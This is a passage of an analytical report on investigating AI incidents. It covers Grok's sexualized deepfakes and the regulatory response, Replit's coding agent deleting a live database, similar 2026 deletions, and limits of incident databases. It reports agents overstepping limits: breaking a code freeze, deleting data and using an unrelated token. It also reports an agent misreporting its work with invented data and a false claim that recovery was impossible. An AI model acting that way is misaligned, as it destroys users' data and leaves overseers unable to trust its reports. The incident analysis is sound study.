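xAI's image and video generator, Grok Imagine, already had a "spicy" mode for sexual content in August 2025, when the company made it free to all users. That month the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other groups asked authorities to investigate. They quoted a journalist who had received topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. In a test on 11 August, Grok did not offer the spicy option for uploaded real photos, but it still made nude videos from images it had generated.

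In late December, X added an image editor to its social network. A user could tag Grok under a stranger's photo, ask it to undress the person and publish the result in the same conversation. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate is based on a random sample of 20,000 of about 4.6 million images.

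Other writers have reported the smaller number as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, but the sample does not support that claim. The number corresponds to about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000, though even the low end is very large for 11 days. The researchers also judged whether images were sexualized, not whether they were illegal.

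X first limited the tool to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*, X made this change under pressure from European regulators, and a European Commission official was still not convinced.

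The company has never published a technical explanation like those it gave in May and July. It blames users, saying in November 2026 that they had violated its terms and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports that the company had already sued one user for getting around Grok's protections. Musk wrote in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, according to Sherwood News' *California AG launches probe into xAI and Grok over sexualized deepfakes*.

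Circumvention may explain some of the most explicit images, but it is a poor explanation for most of the 3 million. If the safeguards had already refused to put real people in revealing clothing, X would not have needed to introduce that restriction on 14 January. The fix was also incomplete. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters tests in which Grok sexualized pictures of people even after users said the subjects had not consented.

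### Product decisions, staffing and risk assessment

The best evidence about product decisions comes from the company. It offered a mode for explicit content and put the image editor inside X. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces a 14 January post in which Musk said that, with explicit content enabled, Grok should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. Undressing real people was therefore against the stated policy, and it is unclear why nothing enforced that policy when the editor launched.

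The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, and X's reports are also public. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found no assessment of Grok in any of the three reports X had produced. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system, but the European Commission has not yet ruled on this.

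The evidence on staffing is weaker. Vergnolle cites a *Washington Post* report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If this is right, the team was short-staffed during all three failures. But a larger team would have prevented them only if it had tested these particular changes and had the authority to delay them, and the public record doesn't show what authority the team had.

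Oregon and Virginia make more serious claims in lawsuits, which no court has yet tested. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate testing before release, filters on requests and results, outside evaluation, and monitoring of how people got around its restrictions. Virginia alleges that the companies saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in such images, as quoted in Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026). The states also cite safety instructions that told Grok to presume good faith and said that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. This detail comes from Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), a machine-written summary of a *Wired* article, so it needs checking against the complaints. If the instructions were among the prompts xAI had promised to publish,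 outsiders could have objected to them before December.

Oregon also cites the company's reports of suspected child exploitation to a national clearinghouse. xAI had sent more than 135,000 since the start of 2025, but fewer than 13,500 initially contained enough information to act on. Reports from xAI and X together rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The rise could reflect better detection as well as more abuse, and not all of the reports concerned Grok's images. The missing information is a clearer organizational failure, though it affected investigators' ability to respond to abuse more than it affected whether Grok produced abusive images.

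### What regulators have done

Authorities opened many cases in 2026, mostly about the images. None of the cases described here had produced a ruling on Grok by early December.

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January to determine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, and whether X should have sent a special risk report before deploying them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The EU has since banned AI tools that digitally undress people, and the ban took effect in the first week of December.

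Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, has used its formal powers to demand information from X. It also ran an audit in February and March using its own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026). But it decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction. It cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images because the law does not cover that kind of generation (Digital Watch, *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). The one problem reported so far in Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) is that some unverified accounts could reach pornography on X. X corrected this, and Ofcom says it was not directly related to the Grok reports that led to the investigation. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. Separately, British MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards (Stanciuc,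 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

French police searched X's Paris office in February as part of a wider inquiry by prosecutors, which covers both Holocaust denial by Grok and the sexualized images, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning in April. In May, Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported that investigating judges had taken charge and that the prosecutor wanted them to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation.

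In the United States, California ordered xAI in January to stop breaking state law, and 35 state attorneys general sent the company a joint letter. They acknowledged that other AI platforms had similar problems but thought Grok deserved special attention (Kelley Drye, *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*). Baltimore sued in March. On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia became the first states to sue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). The defendants include SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which bought xAI in February. Malaysia and Indonesia also took regulatory action (Nairametrics, 2026, *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes*).

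### One map for the three failures

This table puts the main factors on the six system levels and gives the kind of evidence for each. "Possibly" marks a dotted arrow.

| System level | Contributory factor | Failures it contributed to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | British law does not cover images that a standalone chatbot makes | Images on Grok's own site, possibly | Regulator's statement |
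| Regulators and standards bodies | None established | None | Investigations still open |
| Company management | Grok replies in public on X | All three | Company statements and visible use |
| Company management | X leaves Grok out of its risk reports | All three, possibly | X's published reports |
| Technical and operational management | Somebody can bypass the review of prompt changes | "White genocide" answers | Company statement |
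| Technical and operational management | The safety team has two or three people | All three, possibly | Press report on internal documents |
| Technical and operational management | The image editor launches without adequate testing and filters | Images | States' allegations; X's later fix |
| People and processes at the time | Users ask Grok to undress people | Images | Company statement; sample of images |
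| Model, equipment and surroundings | Grok follows a political instruction in unrelated conversations | "White genocide" answers | Company statement |
| Model, equipment and surroundings | Grok repeats extremist material | Antisemitic posts | Company statement; outside expert |

Grok's public replies are the factor with the best evidence for all three failures. In private chats, the faulty prompts would still have produced offensive answers, but Grok would not have published them to X's users itself. The image editor would still have been dangerous, but a stranger could not have had Grok post an undressed image of a woman in reply to her own post. Replying in public passes the counterfactual test because, without it, the failures would have taken a less harmful form. It also helps explain why the failures were worse than those at companies whose chatbots mostly answer in private.

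By July 2025, an analyst with no power to compel evidence could see that a bad change to Grok showed up in its public posts within hours. Looking at the three failures together therefore suggests testing each change in private chats before the public account uses it, in addition to correcting the faulty prompt or filter. But this pattern explains why the faults did so much damage better than it explains why xAI kept introducing them.

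X's failure to assess Grok is a less certain cause. An assessment might have led someone to limit the editor, but X might also have concluded in another report that the risk was low.

### Whether the failures share a cause

Weak control of changes before release is the obvious candidate for a common cause, but this explains little, because any fault that reaches the public has got past whatever controls there were. The specific weaknesses differ. In May 2025 somebody bypassed the review, in July the company apparently accepted a bad instruction, and in December it launched a new product without enforcing its own policy on images of real people. One weakness did recur, since unauthorized prompt changes reached the public in both February and May 2025. This is better evidence of an organizational cause than anything that connects the May incident with the images.

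Another possible explanation is that xAI wanted a chatbot with fewer restrictions than its rivals. This fits the July instruction and the spicy mode. Winters (2026), of the Consumer Federation of America, rejects the idea of "AI gone rogue" and attributes the images to deliberate choices by people at the company. But this explanation covers the May answers only if the change behind them was authorized, contrary to xAI's account, and nobody has published evidence that it was.

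The rival reading is that three different technical faults need not have a common cause. xAI changed Grok often, and hundreds of millions of people used the platforms it ran on, so some failures were likely. Suppose a developer makes 50 changes to a chatbot in a year, each with an independent 2 percent chance of causing a scandal. The chance of three or more scandals is about 8 percent for that developer, but the chance that at least one of ten such developers has three or more is about 56 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the risk of picking out the company with the most scandals and then looking for something wrong with its management.

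This reading explains the number of failures, but not the missed warnings. Before the image editor launched, xAI had seen two bad changes spread across X, had promised round-the-clock monitoring, and had heard from campaigners that its image tool sexualized real people. In a statement on the joint letter, the Pennsylvania attorney general called the misuse "all too predictable". He said this after the fact, but the campaigners had made their August request more than four months earlier. That request mainly concerned celebrities and "spicy" videos, so it covered only part of the problem and not the editing of strangers' photos in replies.

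Internal records could show which of the two readings is right. The most useful would be the approvals for the July instruction and the December editor, including who signed them, what tests they had seen and whether anybody objected. Investigators would also need to know whether xAI ever set up the monitoring team, when the team noticed each failure, and whether it could switch a feature off. If the same managers approved both changes without tests, or the team never did any monitoring, the failures had a common cause that xAI could have removed after May. If reviewers regularly caught other bad changes and missed these for different reasons, the rival reading would be more convincing. Checking how often reviewers caught bad changes would require records of the changes that xAI stopped, which a prosecutor or a plaintiff has little reason to request.

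Few of the open cases are likely to produce all of this. Ofcom can compel X to answer but is examining only X's duties on illegal content. The European Commission is asking about risk assessment before deployment, which could reveal who approved the editor but probably not who changed the prompt in May. Oregon and Virginia can demand internal documents if their lawsuits proceed, though mainly about the images and what the companies told consumers. The French inquiry is the broadest because it also covers Grok's Holocaust denial, but the judges' task is to decide whether anyone committed a crime.

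## The coding agent that deleted a company's database, 2025

In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted the live database of an app it was building for Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes. Replit's website lets people create software by describing what they want, a practice programmers call vibe coding. Lemkin got the data back a day later. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 1152, but nobody has published a log of what the agent did.

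### Deletion during a code freeze

TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes posts in which Lemkin said that by 17 July the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and reports. Lemkin declared a "code and action freeze", an order to leave everything as it was. The agent was under instructions to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, and to show every proposed change first, according to SFist (2025). On 18 July Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

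The agent could do this because Replit used the same database for development and for live data. SaaStr admits that its team had never imagined this. The freeze was only a typed request, and nothing in Replit's platform could enforce it. When Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July, the agent broke it almost immediately.

The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) says Lemkin reported on 19 July that a rollback had worked. Replit had introduced joint rollbacks of code and data two months earlier, and Soto's *Replit App History* (2025) explains that they typically reached back up to seven days. If Lemkin had believed the agent for much longer than a week, he might have lost the data permanently. The machine-written explanation in OECD's *Replit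 AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) nevertheless describes the loss as permanent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced separate development and live databases, easier rollbacks, and a planning mode in which the agent can't change code. He also said the agent had lacked the right internal documentation, which Replit would now provide. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify a live database and can view only a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure reach the live version only when the user approves them.

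The harm was small, and The Stack doubted that "production" was the right word for a quickly built test project. This helps explain why the evidence consists of posts by the user and the vendor.

### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues, whose framework came up briefly in the ChatGPT case, sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent and stay the same from one task to the next. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes information between the model, the user and the tools.
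- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular job. The task may be vague or contradictory, information may be missing or misleading, and tools may fail, hide their errors or give the agent more power than it needs.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. They come last in the chain, and the other two groups make them more likely.

Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent adding payments to a website. It might overlook existing code (observation), fail to realize that subscriptions need repeat billing (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision), or leave out error handling (action). They use these labels to describe visible behaviour and don't assume that agents think like people.

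The framework also lists the records needed to test each group. System factors require documentation, change logs and records from the scaffolding. Contextual factors require the user's prompts, anything else the agent read, and information about what its tools allowed it to do, their state before and after, and the errors they returned. The main evidence for cognitive errors is the log of the model's actions and its reasoning trace, the working text it produces before it acts. Even a complete trace may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

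Users rarely have most of these records. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep complete logs for a set period, whether or not the law requires it, and for longer if somebody needs to investigate.

### The deletion, step by step

| Step | Likely factor | Public evidence | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent works with live data | Contextual: too much access | Replit and SaaStr agree | None needed |
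| Lemkin declares a freeze | System: the scaffolding does not enforce it | SaaStr's account; the second broken freeze | The text the model received |
| The agent's database queries return nothing | Contextual: misleading information; or an error of understanding | The agent's explanation | The queries, their results and the state of the database |
| The agent deletes the data | An error of decision or action | The missing data; the agent's explanation | The exact command; the reasoning trace |
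| The agent says recovery is impossible | Contextual: missing documentation; an error of understanding | The successful rollback; Masad's statement | The documents the agent could read |

The beginning and end of this sequence are well established, but what happened in between is unclear. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish the exact prompts or the full sequence of events. After some 100 hours of work, the freeze instruction might no longer have been in the text that the scaffolding passed to the model. That would be a failure of observation, which Replit could correct by repeating the instruction automatically. If the model received the instruction and overrode it, Replit would need a different model or a technical block.

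The cause of the empty query results is just as uncertain. The data may already have been missing, or the agent may have looked in the wrong place. The agent may also have tried to reorganize the database with a command that happened to empty it.

Fortune (2025) reports that the agent admitted to "panicking" over the empty queries and running commands without permission. This explanation is weak evidence because the agent wrote it afterwards, when Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze". A model that tends to agree with users would probably have accepted that description whatever had happened. The agent was also wrong about the rollback. It rated the severity of its mistake at 95 out of 100, but that score does not measure anything.

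Lemkin's account also has gaps. According to SaaStr, he gave eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, but in The Register's report, his remark about eleven warnings follows a description of a different fault, a database of 4,000 fictional people. His prompts would show what he had forbidden and when.

### The AcciMap

The last column of this table shows where each factor would go in Ezell and colleagues' framework.

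| System level | Contributory factor | Arrow | Place in the agent framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | None established | None | None |
| Regulators and standards bodies | No common security standard for vibe-coding platforms | Dotted | None |
| Company management | Replit markets the agent to people who can't code | Dotted | None |
| Company management | Replit gives every app one shared database | Solid | Contextual, but only as excessive access |
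| Technical and operational management | Replit has no means of enforcing a freeze | Solid | System |
| Technical and operational management | Replit does not give the agent the recovery documentation | Solid, to the false statement | Contextual |
| People and processes at the time | SaaStr's team assumes that the databases are separate | Solid | None |
| People and processes at the time | The agent deletes the data and misinforms Lemkin | Solid, to the harm | Cognitive errors |
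| Model, equipment and surroundings | The model disregards or never receives the freeze | Dotted | System or cognitive |

The shared database passes the counterfactual test most clearly, because with separate databases the same command would have destroyed only test data. An analyst using Ezell and colleagues' framework would record that the agent had too much access, but one using the AcciMap would also ask who had made this the default. Replit already knew that agents could damage data, since it had built a way to undo the damage, but it hadn't prevented it. It began introducing separate databases within days of the deletion, so it may already have been working on them. If so, the order in which it released its features was a management decision, and an analyst could explain it only from Replit's planning records.

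The default is less useful for explaining why the deletion happened to Lemkin in particular. Until then, all Replit apps had used a single database, according to a Replit post excerpted by PulseAugur, a news aggregator. Other users may also have lost data but not reported it to thousands of followers, as Lemkin did.

Replit's marketing is a plausible factor, but hard to prove. Replit called itself "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted the story of an operations manager "with 0 coding skills" who had built useful software. A professional programmer would probably have asked whether test and live data were separate. Replit had also told users in a March 2025 post that the agent handled "all the database configuration automatically", which gave them a reason not to check. But there is no evidence that Lemkin read that post or relied on the slogan, and he knew the software business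 well.

The lack of standards is an even weaker cause. Separating test from live data was already normal practice among programmers, so Replit didn't need a standard to learn about it. A standard would have helped only if an auditor, insurer or large customer had insisted on it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) still lists detailed standards for agents among the things the industry needs to develop. Every vendor lacked such standards, so their absence also doesn't explain why this happened at Replit.

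The agent framework is more useful than the AcciMap at the map's lowest level. An AcciMap box labelled "the agent deletes the data" could cover a missed instruction, a misread result, a bad choice or a badly written command, and each needs a different remedy. The framework separates these errors and lists the records that would show which one occurred. Replit presumably had many of those records and needed no legal powers to read them. Its main remedy, separate databases, didn't depend on which error occurred, because it protects live data from all four.

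### Whether the agent is equipment or an actor

The table puts the agent's actions on the same level as people's actions, and its underlying model on the same level as the equipment. This is a compromise, since there are good arguments for putting the agent on either level.

Classing the agent as equipment treats it as a product that Replit designed, supplied and can change. The agent can't accept responsibility, and only a person or organization can take measures to improve it. Placing it among the people could help a vendor blame an agent that "went rogue", as a manager might blame a careless employee. The Air Canada map put the chatbot on the bottom level, which worked because the chatbot only gave an answer.

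But Replit's agent also did work that a junior programmer might have done. It took instructions from Lemkin, chose commands, acted on the database and reported back. In Rasmussen's hierarchy, staff who control a hazardous process hold this position, and a CAST analyst could treat the agent as a controller. That analyst would ask who supervised the agent, what authority it had and whether it could recover from a mistake, while an analyst who sees only a faulty component may not look beyond the model. An analyst using HFACS, one of the methods that Ezell and colleagues draw on, would have to choose between these views, because HFACS starts from a person's unsafe act.

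Splitting the agent across two levels lets the analyst ask both sets of questions. The analyst can manage the risk of excusing the vendor by tracing each of the agent's actions to at least one decision by a person or organization, such as the decision to give the agent access to live data. For the same reason, the Actor Map should list those people and organizations but not the agent.

### Similar deletions in 2026

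On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, an account by PocketOS's founder, Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full control over PocketOS's Railway account. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway asked for no confirmation. The backups were on the same volume, so PocketOS had to go back to a three-month-old copy.

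This agent also produced a "confession", saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment and had broken its safety rules. But the rule it quoted prohibited destructive git commands, which manage versions of code, and didn't mention storage volumes, so the confession is unreliable even about which rules applied. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that Crane emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model's decision.

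Railway's remedy is the best evidence for that view. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard could already undo it within 48 hours, but deletions through its programming interface were immediate. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the interface, according to Tom's Hardware. With that delay in place, PocketOS could have reversed the deletion at once, whichever model had made the mistake. Railway was promoting agent access to its platform the day before the incident, so an investigator should ask who approved that before the delay covered agents too.

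A Russian news report from July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), described another case, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. The developer had given the model unrestricted permissions, and backups saved only part of the data.

All three cases involved excessive permissions and confusion about where testing ended and live data began. Unenforced instructions contributed at Replit and probably at PocketOS. The cases differed most in their backups, which were complete at Replit, three months out of date at PocketOS until Railway stepped in, and partial in the July case. The later deletions happened despite newer models, but three cases can't show how often agents make such mistakes, especially since people whose permissions stopped an agent in time have little reason to post about it.

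## What the cases share, and how much of them the public databases record

Looking beyond the software added something to the explanation in all six cases, though very little for Claude's bugs. The two developer postmortems have separate rows in the table because their results differed so much. The comparison test is about why the incident happened where it did and not elsewhere, and the prevention test is about new preventive measures.

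| Case | Model-centric explanation | Main addition from higher levels | Counterfactual test | Comparison test | Prevention test | Who obtained the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | The software kept reclassifying Herzberg and reacted too late | Uber removed the second operator and rarely checked video | Met | Partly met | Met | Federal investigators; journalists |
| Cruise | The software misread the collision, and the map was wrong | The car could move after a collision without human approval | Met | Not met | Met | A consultancy and a law firm hired by Cruise |
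| Robodebt | The software spread yearly income evenly | Officials stopped checking pay with employers and left legal advice out of the cabinet proposal | Met | Met | Met | A royal commission |
| ChatGPT's flattery | A new reward signal helped to weaken the main one | OpenAI launched the update despite testers' doubts | Met | Partly met | Met, by OpenAI's own second post | OpenAI |
| Claude's bugs | Three faults in the serving systems | Nobody connected complaints with recent changes | Met, for how long the fault lasted | Not met | Not met | Anthropic |
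| Grok | Faulty instructions, and no effective block on undressing real people | Grok published its answers on X | Met, for how bad the harm was | Partly met | Met | xAI's statements; public posts |
| Replit | The agent deleted data during a freeze | Replit gave every app one shared database | Met | Not met | Barely met | Posts by the user and the vendor |

The main addition to the technical explanation is usually a safeguard that managers had removed, weakened or never built. Some of the systems' errors, such as the Cruise car's misreading of the collision, would have been hard to predict, but the missing safeguards were much more ordinary. A second operator or a separate test database would also have protected people against errors that nobody had thought of.

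Company or operational management was responsible for nearly all of these safeguards. Only Robodebt, which the government ran itself, has strong evidence of a cause at the level of government or regulators. This may be because only the Royal Commission could question ministers, although federal investigators did examine Arizona's oversight of Uber, and the evidence that this oversight contributed to the crash is still weak. Six cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that an analyst with little time should start with the two management levels.

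The comparison test was the hardest to meet. Robodebt met it because investigators could compare the scheme with the department's own earlier practice. The other cases either had no comparison as good or, as with Claude, had one that favoured the technical explanation.

Compulsory powers helped more in showing what people had known than in finding the missing safeguards. The public knew that Uber had only one operator in the car long before the final report. Grok's replies were visible on X, and Replit's use of a shared database became known within days. But it took a royal commission to establish how the legal advice on Robodebt had failed to reach cabinet. Access wasn't always enough. Cruise's lawyers could question any employee, but their instructions didn't cover who had approved the rule that let the car move.

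### The same cases in the AI Incident Database

Most incidents never get an investigation like these, so an analyst has to start from a database entry. The AI Incident Database lists the Uber crash as Incident 4, the Cruise crash as Incident 726, Robodebt as Incident 57 and the Replit deletion as Incident 1152. It has several entries for Grok, including Incident 1072 for the "white genocide" answers. It appears to have none for ChatGPT's flattery, so someone who relied on the database would miss OpenAI's account.

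The next table shows which system levels a reader can learn about from each entry's description and from the headlines and opening lines of its linked reports. The full articles sometimes contain more information.

| Case | Linked reports | Labelled main cause | Levels covered | Important factor missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 25 | AI | Government; people at the time; model | Uber's removal of the second operator |
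| Cruise | 4 | AI | Regulators, in the aftermath only; people at the time; model | The lack of human approval before the car moved |
| Robodebt | 39 | AI | All six | The legal advice of 2014 |
| Grok, May 2025 | 22 | Human | Operational management; model | The similar prompt change three months earlier |
| Replit | 5 | AI | People and processes at the time; model | The shared database |

The Robodebt entry supports the most complete map. Its reports cover the Ombudsman, the Senate inquiry and the tribunal, which had set aside 960 debt decisions out of 2,699 appeals. In one report, the head of the department largely blames recipients for not engaging with the department. An analyst could use the reports to fill in boxes at every level of the map, but not to draw the arrow from the missing legal advice to the cabinet's approval. The reports cover the inquiry's hearings but not its findings.

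The Uber entry is more lopsided. One report opens with Arizona officials promising light oversight, and at least seven mention the television show that the operator was streaming. A map based on these reports would show a distracted operator, faulty software and a permissive state, with almost nothing about Uber's management in between. The NTSB's report isn't among the entry's 25 reports, though an article in The Register describes part of it.

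Three of the four Cruise reports concern a settlement of $8 million to $12 million with the injured woman. The two investigations that Cruise published are missing. The description mentions the suspension of Cruise's operations but not the accusation that the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Newspapers reported that accusation within about a week of the suspension (for example, The Christian Science Monitor's *A robotaxi, a collision, and the bumpy road to an AI future*), so its omission comes from which articles people submitted.

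The cause labels are the least useful part of the entries. A machine assigns them using a classification from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), based on which entity the sources present as the main cause. Robodebt is labeled "AI", although inquiries traced most of the harm to officials. Grok's answers in May are labeled "human" and "intentional", probably because of xAI's statement about an unauthorized change, which appears as an update in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). If so, a company can influence how the database classifies the cause by quickly publishing its own explanation.

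Another field classes Robodebt as outside the public sector, although a government department ran it. In the Replit entry, the list of alleged developers and deployers includes the agent itself and "Enterprise AI systems", which don't help someone build an Actor Map of people and organizations. None of the fields shown in these entries records a management decision or connects one factor with another.

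The AI Incident Database is better at connecting incidents. Editors have linked the Grok entry for May to the one for July, *Incident 1146*, which has 34 reports. One article in the database lists what xAI promised in May, so a reader can compare those promises with what happened two months later. An analyst looking for a shared cause would begin with that comparison. The automatic suggestions of related incidents are much worse. Those for the Replit deletion include an incident in which a security robot fell into a fountain.

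### What studies of the whole database found

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AIID as of March 2025. They accept the criticism that press reports usually contain too little detail for developers to learn how to avoid the same failure. They make an exception for Macrae's study of the Uber crash, which drew on public reports but could go into detail because official investigators had published so much. They also warn against treating the number of reports as a measure of attention, because a single volunteer often collects most of the articles on an incident. One volunteer reported stopping the search when new articles added nothing new or time ran out.

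The AIID has tried to get better evidence from the companies involved. Since 2023 its editors have tagged official responses from developers and deployers, hoping for the kind of disclosure common in cybersecurity. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports on 48 incidents, but 97 percent of them did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded what victims or lawmakers had said, or quoted a spokesperson who blamed someone else. Only five were proactive statements from the developer or deployer, and these promised improvement without explaining what the company had learned or would do differently. OpenAI's second post on ChatGPT's flattery was unusually informative by comparison.

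A response was no more likely when it was clear which company was responsible. The same organization was both developer and deployer in almost 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. These organizations have the most complete records of what went wrong, because no other firm holds part of the evidence.

Richards and colleagues argue that the database is more valuable as a record of how society reacts. Their main example is a New Jersey high school where fake nude images of students circulated in 2023. The entry has 21 tagged responses, and they think a reader could begin to map what the victims, parents, school, police and legislators did. That would be a good start on an Actor Map, but it would describe the aftermath, like the second column of causes in the Cruise case, and wouldn't explain how the images came to be made.

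When companies don't explain an incident, outside experts can try to infer the cause. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes a procedure for this called the Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme. An annotator first identifies what the system was for, which is nearly always clear from press coverage. The annotator then checks what technology was used in earlier incidents with the same goal, and combines this with expert knowledge to suggest the likely technology and technical causes. Each label is either "known" or "potential", and a potential label serves much the same purpose as a dotted arrow on an AcciMap.

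In a first batch of 41 incidents, 48.68 percent of the labels were known and 51.32 percent were potential. The average incident had 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 technical causes, for a total of about 304 labels, of which 148 were known. If all of the roughly 49 goals were known, only about 99 of the 255 methods and technical causes were, or 39 percent. The known share of technical causes is therefore probably lower than the overall figure.

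The procedure could also become circular. If the experts guess wrongly about the first few failures of translation software, later annotators will find those guesses when they look up similar incidents, and may repeat them. Keeping the potential labels separate helps, as long as people who count causes don't add the two kinds together.

The larger limitation is that the scheme covers only technical causes. It has no label for management failures, so an analyst who counted its labels would find none. Pittaras and McGregor recognize that incidents have other causes too and planned to add perspectives from fields such as AI governance.

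*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 188 of the database's more than 750 incidents had labels for goals, methods and failures. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University had labeled 214 entries, which may overlap with those 188, but its scheme classifies harms more than causes. Repeated work on CSET's definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but didn't eliminate it.

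Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the technical scheme also fits badly when a system does harm without a technical failure, as with deepfakes. Robodebt is similar, since its software averaged incomes as officials had intended.

Even the dates of an incident can be hard to establish. Paeth and colleagues discuss a Dutch scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended, since some of the children went into foster care. To apply the counterfactual test, an analyst must at least know that a decision came before the harm it supposedly caused.

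Paeth and colleagues also point out that some facts can't be known. Developers may never have logged what their system did, or may have lost the logs. Nor can anyone observe whether the harm would have occurred without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues don't see this as a reason to give up on investigating incidents, because aviation and cybersecurity investigators work with similar uncertainty.

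### Company filings as evidence about management

Financial filings are a limited source for the management levels that the press misses. Companies registered with the US securities regulator have to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 18,229 filings by 328 companies and matched them, by type of risk, to the 1,901 incidents that had filings both before and after. In half of these incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and didn't do so in its next filing.

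Coverage depended heavily on who bore the harm. Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. This is to be expected in documents written for investors, because claims against a company can cost it money and damage to public debate rarely gives any one person a claim.

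A disclosure made before an incident could still help a multi-level analyst, as evidence that the company's management recognized that kind of danger. Such disclosures existed for 45 percent of the matched incidents, and for 93 percent of Tesla's. But almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, from which an analyst can learn almost nothing about a particular product or decision. Filings made after an incident are no better, since only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led to a revision that referred to the specific technology, product or harm.

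Most incidents have no such filings. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no registered company. Their sample excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. It also excludes Anthropic and X, so it doesn't cover the chatbot cases. A government scheme like Robodebt has no such filings either, because it has no investors to inform.

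### What many thin records can show

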